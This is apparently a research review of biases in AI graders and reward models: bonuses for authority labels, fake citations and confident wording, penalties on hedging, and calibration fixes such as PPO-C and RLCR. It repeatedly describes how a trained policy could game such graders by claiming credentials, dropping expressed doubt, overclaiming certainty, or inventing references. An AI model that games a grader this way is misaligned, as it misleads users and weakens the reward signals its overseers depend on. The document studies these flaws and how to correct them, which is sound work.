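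Several differences between the two experiments could explain the opposite results. Ye and colleagues added a single invented source written to fit the answer. Feuer and colleagues added whole lists, or five to seven references chosen to suit GPT-4's answer and not necessarily the smaller model's. The benchmark's standard instructions also ask for concise answers in which every part is relevant, so the judge had a stated reason to mark down padding. Many of the questions concern programming, where a formal bibliography looks out of place. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was also not among the six that Ye and colleagues used.

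Neither experiment varied these features one at a time. It would help to test how GPT-4o-mini scores the answer with one well-matched reference added, and with an equally long passage of irrelevant text that contains no references. If the irrelevant text lowered the score just as much, the loss would come from padding and be weak evidence about the effect of authority.

The sign of the effect matters most for training. If a judge deducts points for references, the mathematics of the previous section applies with the opposite sign, and the policy learns to omit references, including real ones. If a judge rewards one reference but penalizes seven, a policy trained against it would probably learn to include one. The overall sign for "references" may therefore depend on how many the starting policy tends to write.

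### Newer judges and false answers with citations

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested judges on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. For each question, the judges chose between a correct answer and a wrong one with invented citations and academic jargon, presented in random order. The instructions asked only which answer was correct, so the judges had no reason to reward good presentation. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance.

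The result is direct evidence because these judges were grading, but it does not show how large the bonus is. The correct answers had also been made casual or hesitant, and no score is given for the unaltered pairs. Some of the errors may have occurred because the judges might have accepted the misconceptions even without a citation.

A companion test in the same paper made the wrong answers emphatic instead of adding citations and jargon, and again made the correct ones hesitant. The same three judges were right between 92.4% and 99.0% of the time. Both tests drew on TruthfulQA, so neither hesitant wording nor a general ignorance of the facts seems likely to explain most of the errors in the citation test. The citations and jargon are the more likely cause, but the procedure added both at once and so cannot separate their effects.

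The size of the errors is also surprising given Ye and colleagues' results. They found stronger biases on preference data than on factual questions, and suggested that judges are less susceptible to bias when the answers clearly differ in quality. Lai and colleagues, whose automated search for judge biases also used graded pairs, found something closer to the opposite. Averaged over seven judges, their rewrites raised the error rate most in mathematics, by 11.1 points, even though the judges had originally made the fewest errors there. A judge can apparently be accurate in a subject and still make more errors when someone rewrites the wrong answer to appeal to it.

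Across all subjects, the average increase was 6.9 points. This figure pools every bias that the search confirmed, including preferences for novelty and exact wording, so it does not measure the effect of authority alone. It is probably also somewhat too high, because Lai and colleagues kept a bias only if it raised the judge's error rate on a benchmark called JudgeBench, then reported the average increase on that same benchmark. Some rewrites will have passed this filter by luck. The researchers did address one of the confounds described above by checking that neither greater length nor altered answers explained the increases.

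Larger Qwen2.5 judges had fewer confirmed biases: 48 for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 for the one with 7 billion and 19 for the one with 14 billion. But the rewrites raised the largest model's error rate by 10.1 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the smallest. The smallest had less accuracy to lose because it was already wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

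### Labels that name the author

Putting a label outside the answer avoids most of the confounds, because the answer's text does not change. Marioriyad and colleagues followed each pair of answers with one line about each answer's author. They asked six judges which answer was better, then swapped the labels and asked again. They measured how much the swap changed the rate at which each judge chose the first answer.

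On 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, swapping "a human expert in the field" with "an unknown source" changed GPT-4o's choices by 18 percentage points. Swapping "a human author" with the unknown source changed them by 7, which with 100 pairs is only seven verdicts. If the two answers were otherwise evenly matched, an 18-point change would mean that the expert label won 59% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a bonus:

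$$b = \ln\frac{0.59}{0.41} \approx 0.36$$

The bonus of 0.36 is close to the 0.405 used as an illustration in the previous section. It was probably larger on close pairs, because no label could have changed the verdict where one answer was clearly better.

Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated had larger effects on some judges. In a set of 100 pairs of creative texts, swapping the labels changed GPT-4o's choices by 8 points, Llama 3 70B's by 46, Claude 3 Haiku's by 65 and Qwen3-235B's by 74. Part of this may be a penalty for the word "uneducated", which few authors would call themselves, rather than a bonus for education. Labels giving the author's gender changed choices by no more than 6 points in either direction, with no consistent pattern, so the judges were not responding to just any label.

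The judges' written reasons don't reliably reveal the effect. On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the education label in 76% of its reasons and Gemma 3 27B in 58%, but the other four judges mentioned it in 7% or fewer. On the creative texts, Qwen3-235B's rate fell to 13%, although the label had its largest effect there. Ye and colleagues' judges, by contrast, openly praised fake citations, perhaps because a citation is part of the answer and so seems legitimate to praise.

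### Names and universities on scientific papers

Automated peer review is a more realistic version of the label test. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini act as editor and reviewer for ten articles from *PNAS*. They randomly varied the author's name and university but kept each manuscript's text fixed. The prestigious universities were Harvard and Stanford, and their less prestigious counterparts in the same states were Bridgewater State and California State, Stanislaus. The model gave 402,500 responses in all.

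GPT-4o-mini could tell from the text alone who wrote six of the ten papers, so the researchers reworded titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty was 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons. A less prestigious university also raised the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, though this result is statistically weaker. Showing any name and university lowered that rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with showing none.

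These effects are small, and the choice of papers may be one reason. *PNAS* had already published all ten, so few were close to rejection. Howell and colleagues expect a larger penalty for borderline manuscripts but did not test any.

They call the penalty a bias because the text was identical, so the university's name carried no information about the paper across the experiment. But each request showed the model only one manuscript with one university, and a reviewer who cannot inspect the data might reasonably treat a university's reputation as weak evidence of how carefully someone collected it. This objection matters when judging whether the model is unfair, but it matters less for training, because a policy that learned to write "our group at Stanford" would earn the same bonus without having a group or a reputation.

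Howell and colleagues also describe two audits by other researchers. In one, language models rated more than 1,000 economics papers and gave higher marks to those attributed to elite institutions and prominent male authors than to the same papers without names. In the other, nine models rated machine learning papers and consistently favored those from highly ranked institutions. Some biases were faint in the models' ratings but reappeared in the probabilities they assigned to each possible rating. Developers who use a judge's expected grade as the reward train on those probabilities, so they could be rewarding a preference that an audit of the final grades would miss.

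### Models answering questions, not grading

Two larger studies vary authority more systematically, but they are only indirect evidence about graders, since their models were not grading.

Mammen and colleagues tested their one-line endorsements on eleven models, using questions in mathematics, law and medicine and four ranks of endorser in each subject. Wrong endorsements generally had more influence when the endorser ranked higher. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 on one set of medical questions, accuracy fell by 1.9 points when a first-year medical student backed the wrong answer, by 3.3 for a third-year student, by 9.3 for a chief resident and by 35.6 for a board-certified physician. The physician's wrong endorsement also made the model more certain of its answers.

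The pattern has exceptions, and some of them cast doubt on the baseline. On the mathematics questions, Qwen-2.5-14B became more accurate after wrong endorsements, by 18.5 points when they came from a high-school student and 11.4 when they came from a professor. Trust in the endorser cannot explain this improvement. The extra line may have made the model more likely to answer in the expected form, since the researchers read its choice directly from the probabilities of the answer letters rather than from a written solution.

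In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers collected correct answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without saying who had written them. They recorded the model's internal activity on each set and calculated the average difference. Subtracting this difference from the model's activity while it answered other questions made it less easily swayed by misleading endorsements from named experts. The model may therefore represent an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways. If graders do the same, a policy could get some of the benefit of claiming a credential just by writing like an expert.

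In the benchmark by Khurana and colleagues, a separate judge checked the models' responses for errors. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate by 3.2 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and up to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers interpret this as models denying correct facts. If citations simply made claims more believable, errors on true claims should have fallen.

In Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by between 6.5 and 13.9 points. These three models also had the largest increases in errors on true claims. The citations may have looked doubtful and made the models more likely to reject any claim that came with one. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims, and DeepSeek V3.2 barely changed on false ones.

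Khurana and colleagues used 480 publications and other venues in four tiers of prestige, and found negligible effects for the tier and for the apparent origin of the author's surname. A person's rank mattered a great deal in Mammen and colleagues' experiment, but neither study varied both people and journals, so it is unclear whether the results differ because models respond differently to people and journals or because the tasks were different.

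*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) criticises research on authority for assuming that more authority always brings more compliance. The results for references support that criticism. GPT-4o-mini marked answers down for including references, and three models seem to have treated claims as less credible when they came with references. The evidence for expert labels and endorsements fits the assumption better.

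### Credentials an answer claims for itself

Direct tests of first-person credentials are hard to find. None of the grading experiments above adds a sentence such as "as a physician" to an answer and measures the change in its score.

The closest evidence comes from a study of legal examinations in India. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reports that graders found it jarring when models began an answer with phrases such as "As an aspiring Advocate on Record...", which refers to a professional qualification for lawyers. The study did not compare the same answers with and without the phrase, and "aspiring" expresses an ambition more than a credential. Still, the models used such phrases even though the prompts told them to leave out this kind of commentary, so the starting frequency of these phrases is not always zero.

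The label experiments also leave the question open. In Marioriyad and colleagues' test, the person running the evaluation, who had no stake in the result, told the judge that an expert wrote the answer, whereas a credential inside an answer comes from the party that benefits if the judge believes it. A judge that knows it is grading a language model might also recognise the claim as false and deduct points. The effect of a first-person credential could therefore be smaller than GPT-4o's 18-point shift for an expert label, or negative.

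A suitable test would be easy to run. It would add one of three sentences to each of a set of right and wrong answers to the same questions: a relevant credential ("As a food microbiologist"), an irrelevant one ("As a tax lawyer"), or a neutral remark of the same length. Comparing the relevant credential with the neutral remark would control for length, and the irrelevant credential would show whether the grader responds to expertise in the subject or to any professional title.

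## Confident wording and the penalty on expressed doubt

The strong evidence on confident framing comes from annotators' choices, reward models' scores, and comparisons of policies before and after training. In ordinary prose, graders seem to penalise admissions of doubt more than they reward emphatic wording.

### From annotators to policies

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, divided expressions of confidence into strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's". A plain statement has neither. They searched four public preference datasets that the open-source project OpenAssistant had used to train a reward model. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of chosen texts and 2.95% of rejected ones, so annotators did not favour them. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. When one text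 had a weakener and the other had a strengthener, annotators chose the one with the weakener 8% less often. Plain text had a 9% advantage over both.

The reward model ranked the three styles in the same order, but with much larger gaps. On questions about capital cities, plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and weakened statements implies a 99.7% win rate for the plain ones, whereas the annotators' 9% preference corresponds to a gap of less than 0.2 points. Short answers about capitals may not resemble most of the training text, which could explain some of the exaggeration.

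Zhou and colleagues also compared policies from different stages of training. Base models, which had only learned to predict text, used more weakeners than strengtheners, and so did a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on instructions. In models also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), strengtheners were more common. This is consistent with a preference passing from annotators to the reward model and then to the policy, but the evidence for these steps comes from different systems. OpenAI and Meta trained the policies, and neither used OpenAssistant's reward model.

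### Deleting doubt without adding emphasis

Suppose a policy is unsure how long cooked rice keeps and writes, "I'm not sure, but I think four days." A penalty on doubt would teach it to write only "Four days", whereas a bonus for confidence would teach it to write "I can tell you with certainty".

The penalty is easier to learn because the policy already gives many answers without hedging. If a policy hedges 30% of its answers, a penalty of 0.405 points at a beta of 0.1 would reduce that share to less than 1%, by the same odds formula that applies to a bonus.

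Removing hedges is also harder to notice, since an auditor who counts phrases like "I'm certain" will find no increase. But it still changes how people treat the answer. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 participants saw the beginning of an AI system's answer to a trivia question and decided whether to rely on it or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

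The extra strengtheners in RLHF models are consistent with this account. Forty of the 49 prompts in that comparison asked the model to express its certainty, which discouraged plain statements. Of the two remaining styles, hedging and emphasis, a policy trained against a grader like OpenAssistant's would produce emphasis. Without such a request, models mostly don't express doubt. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, but only 2.1% were assertive.

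### Confidence scores attached to identical answers

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by adding numerical confidence scores to answers without changing the answers themselves. They used pairs from a benchmark that labels one answer as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). Each score appeared in a line such as "Confidence: 9", with high scores drawn from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

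| Condition | What the reward model compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Chosen and rejected answers without scores | It usually preferred the chosen answer |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen answer with a low score, rejected answer with a high one | It preferred the rejected answer much more often |
| Chosen with confidence | The same chosen answer with a high and a low score | It favoured the high score |
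| Rejected with confidence | The same rejected answer with a high and a low score | It favoured the high score |

A low score usually suits a rejected answer better, so the last result shows that the preference for high scores did not depend on the answer's quality. The preference was weaker, but still present, when the researchers removed the instruction explaining the scores. No condition compared a scored answer with the same answer unscored, so we can't tell from this test whether high scores earned a bonus or low ones drew a penalty.

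Leng and colleagues also asked policies to rate their own confidence on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. The scores ranged widely before RLHF, but most were near the top of the scale afterwards. This happened both with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model, and with DPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs.

Their own training runs give better evidence about the cause. They measured *expected calibration error*, which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

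$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_k - \text{confidence}_k\big|$$

Here *n_k* is the number of answers in group *k* and *n* is the total. A policy that always claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

Ordinary PPO lowered calibration error on four of six datasets when Llama-3-8B answered without written reasoning. But the prompts in that run never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to reward. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, and the reward model scored it along with the answer. Calibration error then ended above its starting level on five of the six datasets. On TruthfulQA, the sum of accuracy and calibration error was 0.87 before training and 0.99 after this run. For a policy that is overconfident throughout, that sum equals its average stated confidence, so this policy's stated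 confidence was near 100% on almost every question, while its accuracy was 44%.

### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues' first correction, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. They attached both a high score *h* and a low score *l* to each chosen answer *y_c* and each rejected answer *y_r*, then minimised the average of

$$-\ln\sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)\;-\;\ln\sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

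where *R* is the reward model's score and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term falls when a chosen answer scores higher with high confidence, and the second when a rejected answer scores higher with low confidence. No one has to check which answers are true. The weakness is that the labels record preferences, so if annotators chose an answer because of an invented reference, the retrained model learns that confidence suits it.

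The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what remains, and adjusts that score:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score of the bare answer, Δ is a running average of recent scores, *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *w* is a weight, set to 2 in the paper. If the running average is 1, an answer with a bare score of 3 gets a final score of 5 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence, while an answer with a bare score of 0 gets −1 at full confidence and 1 at zero confidence. High confidence therefore raises the final score only for answers whose bare score is above the running average.

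At full confidence and a weight of 2, the reward equals 2*r̂* − Δ, so, as a side effect, a credential that adds 0.4 to the bare score adds 0.8 to the reward. The adjustment is also linear in *s*, so a policy whose expected score is even slightly above average earns the most reward by claiming complete certainty.

The results below are for Llama-3-8B without written reasoning. The last measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half.

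| Dataset and training | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, before RLHF | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.589 |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.582 |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO with confidence requested | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.511 |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-M | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.557 |
| CommonsenseQA, PPO-C | 0.046 | 77.0% | 0.584 |
| TruthfulQA, before RLHF | 0.461 | 41.1% | 0.551 |
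| TruthfulQA, PPO | 0.425 | 46.5% | 0.544 |
| TruthfulQA, PPO with confidence requested | 0.548 | 44.1% | 0.525 |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-M | 0.399 | 47.0% | 0.581 |
| TruthfulQA, PPO-C | 0.349 | 44.6% | 0.486 |

Both corrections reduced calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy. They did less to make stated confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C had the lowest calibration error, but its AUC was slightly below chance. An overconfident policy can reduce its calibration error just by lowering its stated confidence on every answer, which does not help a user pick out the wrong ones.

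When Leng and colleagues raised *w* from 0.5 to 2, the calibration error on CommonsenseQA fell from 0.155 to 0.046, but the policy's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark also fell, from 14.7 to 13.7.

### Newer reward models still penalise doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and the leader of a major reward model benchmark. They proposed an ideal ordering for a grader that knows the subject. With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for added uncertainty, it is

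$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

A right answer should beat a wrong one even if it is hedged, and a hedged wrong answer should beat a direct wrong one.

The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points. All five models also scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones overall. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the benchmark leader, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher only 2.4% of the time. It also scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time on that test.

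The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, while OpenAssistant's older model lost 9.4. The older model had less accuracy to lose because it was often close to guessing, but there is no evidence in this comparison that the problem is solved in newer reward models.

LLM judges can share this bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that they were biased against answers with epistemic markers (phrases that express certainty or doubt), while human judges who had a reference answer were not. The human test used only 100 examples, but it suggests that people care less about wording when they can check the answer. Three newer LLM judges showed little of this bias in the TruthfulQA test described earlier.

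### When directness is good style

When an answer to a question about rice is correct, adding "I'm not entirely sure" doesn't help the reader, so it is reasonable for a grader to score the direct version higher. This preference becomes a fault if the grader rewards directness just as much when the answer is wrong.

On the MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time. On the questions it ranked incorrectly, where doubt was justified, the figure was 98.6%. It preferred the direct version of wrong answers 97.6% of the time.

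One reward model, from the Allen Institute for AI, did better on PlausibleQA, a dataset of questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the direct version of the right answer in 84.6% of the questions it ranked correctly but only 23.5% of those it ranked incorrectly. This was the only case in Fein and colleagues' results where a reward model preferred hedged wrong answers to direct ones.

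Rewarding every hedge would also be a mistake. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a user study in which hedging only an AI partner's incorrect turns cut users' acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%, with no significant effect on correct ones. When the system placed hedges using its own estimate of uncertainty, 31% of them were on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns fell from 87% to 49%.

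### Removing the direction for doubt

Fein and colleagues corrected the bias inside the reward model without retraining it. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, its final-layer activation **h**. The researchers averaged this activation over hedged answers and over plain ones, using the same questions and answers for both, then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length one:

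$$\mathbf{p} = \text{normalise}\big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{plain}}\big)$$

The result, **p**, is the direction in which hedging moves the activation. They then subtracted whatever part of an activation lay along it:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If a hedge moves the activation 3 units along **p** and the final layer deducts 0.8 points per unit, the hedge lowers the score by 2.4 points. Setting α to 1 gives every answer a value of zero along **p**, which removes this deduction.

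| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging, before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

Average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The remaining preference for direct wording also matched the model's accuracy more closely. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the direct version of the right answer in 65.4% of the questions it ranked correctly and 33.7% of those it ranked incorrectly. The strong bias against hedging had apparently been hiding some information about which questions the model could rank correctly.

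Because the probe came from one fixed phrase, it might have detected only that phrase. To test this, the researchers looked at 257 pairs of ordinary benchmark answers where the correction changed the reward model's choice. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred answers at 3.29 on average, compared with 2.40 for the other answers. The probe therefore works on other wording, though the difference in ratings is modest.

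Removing too much can discard useful information. When answers carried a label of low, medium or high confidence, the label Skywork-Llama-8B preferred correlated with correctness at 0.35. Fully removing the directions for these labels cut the correlation to 0.13, while removing them at half strength left it unchanged.

The same method failed for sycophancy. To see why, Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations. These separated hedged from plain answers well (AUC 0.81 to 1.00), and removing a single direction lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. Hedging therefore lies mostly along one direction. The classifiers were much worse at separating agreement with a user's wrong claim from agreement with a right one (AUC 0.49 to 0.77). The model represents the two kinds of agreement similarly, so removing one also removes the other. On MMLU, the correction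 reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of giving in to wrong suggestions from 50.0% to 36.2%, but it also reduced the rate of accepting helpful ones from 82.6% to 37.2%.

The study did not train policies against the corrected reward models, so it is unknown how much more such policies would hedge. Other changes to the reward could counteract the correction, since a penalty on length can make a policy more confident.

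### Overconfidence in current models

Leading models in 2026 are still often overconfident, but this varies by model and task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in spotting AI-generated portraits was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

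Models tend to be more overconfident on difficult work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), three models estimated their chance of completing computer terminal tasks before starting and overestimated it by 13 to 41 points. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, although it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle.

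These studies did not compare models before and after training against a learned grader, so they can't show that graders caused the overconfidence. Training on verified correctness, which needs no learned grader, could also cause it. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes systematic overconfidence in reasoning models trained this way. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that if a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance.

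Graders can also be overconfident. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models overstated their confidence in their own verdicts by 16 and 18 points. A developer who used such a judge's probabilities as the reward would give too much credit to the wrong answers the judge accepts.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Calibration rewards make the policy's payoff depend on whether its stated confidence turns out to be accurate. The best-known version is RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sets out. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence, the reward is

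$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. For a policy with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the best choice is *q* = *p*. A policy that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.36 if its stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.20 if its stated confidence is 100%. With accurate confidence the expected reward is *p*², so being right more often still increases the reward.

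*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) considers several alternative penalty formulas, including the absolute difference between *q* and *z*. When an answer has a 60% chance of being right, that penalty averages 0.48 for a stated confidence of 60% and 0.40 for 100%, so it rewards overclaiming. A logarithmic penalty does make honesty the best report for a given answer. But when the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the penalty for an honest report averages 0.69, more than the expected reward of 0.50 for correctness. The policy would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which incurs no penalty.

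*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a simpler scheme that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which is above zero when *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Abstaining scores better on average below that threshold, which is 50% for a λ of 1 and about 99% for a λ of 100.

These rewards do not always produce the behaviour the formulas predict. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that policies trained with RLCR still used the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. One reason, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), is that GRPO learns only from values the policy already writes, so it can rarely reward 60% if the policy nearly always writes 95%. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated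 LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a trade-off between accuracy and calibration as the weight on the Brier term changes.

Some graders create the opposite incentive. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to write image captions, and a policy could game its judge by hedging systematically. To prevent this, the method multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each hedge beyond a free allowance, so five excess hedges cut the reward by about 39%.

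RLCR also needs a reliable value for *z*. Mathematics problems with known answers provide one, but for open-ended questions a developer may have to use a judge's verdict. The best *q* is then the probability that the judge will accept the answer. If a policy is right half the time, and the judge accepts every right answer and 40% of the wrong ones, the policy gets the highest expected reward by stating 70% confidence.

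## Citations produced to look well sourced

Post-training, the set of stages that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can make a model invent references far more often, especially when a user asks for sources. The evidence suggests but does not prove that graders' rewards cause this. The largest study compared existing models without changing any reward, and the clearest training run that rewarded citations used a fixed formula instead of a learned grader.

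### Three explanations for an invented reference

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps and wants two academic sources, and the model cites a paper that does not exist. The model may have been unable to recall a suitable paper and written the most plausible substitute. If so, models should invent more references when real ones are harder to recall, and models that know more should invent fewer. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites 2023 figures that fit this explanation, in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%.

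Instruction-following may also cause fabricated citations. A model that has learned to do what users ask can supply two references in the right format without knowing two real ones. This can happen without any reward for citations. If this is the cause, the problem should appear mainly when a prompt asks for sources.

The third account is reward hacking. A grader that cannot open a reference gives an invented one the same credit as a real one, so training makes both more common. If this account is right, invented citations should become more common during training even when nobody asks for sources, and changing the reward should change how often they appear.

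These causes can combine, since a model that could recall a suitable paper would not need to invent one to satisfy a user or earn a reward.

### A preregistered comparison

Naboulsi filed the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. The study has 900 questions from three domains: US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Each domain has 100 questions in each of three cells.

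| Cell | What the question concerns | What a truthful answer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Known-real | Existing, widely cited work | Cite it |
| Obscure-but-real | Existing work with 2 to 49 citations | Cite it, or admit not knowing it |
| Unanswerable | Work that does not exist | Say that no such work is known |

Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, answered the questions. The three model families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each had a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained on preference pairs with DPO, and a final release. For two families, the last training step was reinforcement learning with rewards that rules can verify.

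Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts: the question alone, a request for at least two academic citations, a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and a request, with no mention of sources, for at least three substantial paragraphs. The 43,200 answers contained 40,840 citations.

Software looked up the citations in bibliographic databases, and an LLM judge with web search reviewed those the software could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained any fabricated citation.

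On obscure-but-real questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the increase came in the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, when the model imitates answers and no grader scores what it writes. The odds of fabrication were about 10 times higher than for base models after that stage, about 17 times higher after DPO, and still about 17 times higher after the final stage.

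The odds rose by a further factor of about 1.7 during DPO, the stage closest to training against a learned grader. Citations per answer also rose during DPO, by between 53% and 75% in the three families, and hardly changed afterward. A preference for citations would produce this pattern, but DPO may also have made the answers longer.

The base models rarely cited anything, so their low starting rate of fabricated citations does not show that they cited accurately. Only 5.3% of the 13-billion-parameter base model's answers included a citation, compared with 76.3% for its final version.

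### The effect of asking for sources

The clearest result comes from changing the prompt while holding the model fixed. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, so there are two sets of estimates.

| Checkpoints | Fabricated, bare question | Fabricated, citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original twelve | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained, original twelve | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
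| Base, all fifteen | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Post-trained, all fifteen | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 points more in post-trained checkpoints than in base ones. Across all fifteen checkpoints, the difference was 41.5 points. The three original base models mostly stopped citing when asked. For reasons Naboulsi does not know, the base model added later, Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained one, and its fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

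Longer answers have more room for references, so the prompt that asked for several paragraphs serves as a control. Post-trained checkpoints fabricated references in 45.5% of answers to that prompt, 28.4 percentage points less than in answers to the prompt that asked for citations. Asking for longer answers therefore explains only part of the increase in fabrication.

Part of the rest comes from the number of citations, since an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one. Adjusting for the number of citations reduced the interaction's odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28 on fifteen checkpoints. But the request itself changes how many citations an answer has, so the adjustment does not cleanly separate a tendency to cite more from a tendency to fabricate any given citation.

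Missing knowledge cannot fully explain the fabrication, because the same model with the same gaps fabricated about twice as often when asked for sources. That increase is quite consistent with instruction-following. The 34.2% rate on questions that didn't ask for sources is less so, unless those questions implied that references were wanted.

### A preference model that sees only citations

Naboulsi also tested whether a grader that never checks sources would favour post-trained answers. The grader was a logistic regression on the number of citations, how well they followed a standard format, how plausible their author names looked, and how plausible their venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on two model families and tested it on 3,600 pairs of base and post-trained answers from the third. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs.

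Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations, and plausible names and venues added little. In 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%. The model scored 856 of those pairs as ties and scored the post-trained answer higher in 38 of the other 48.

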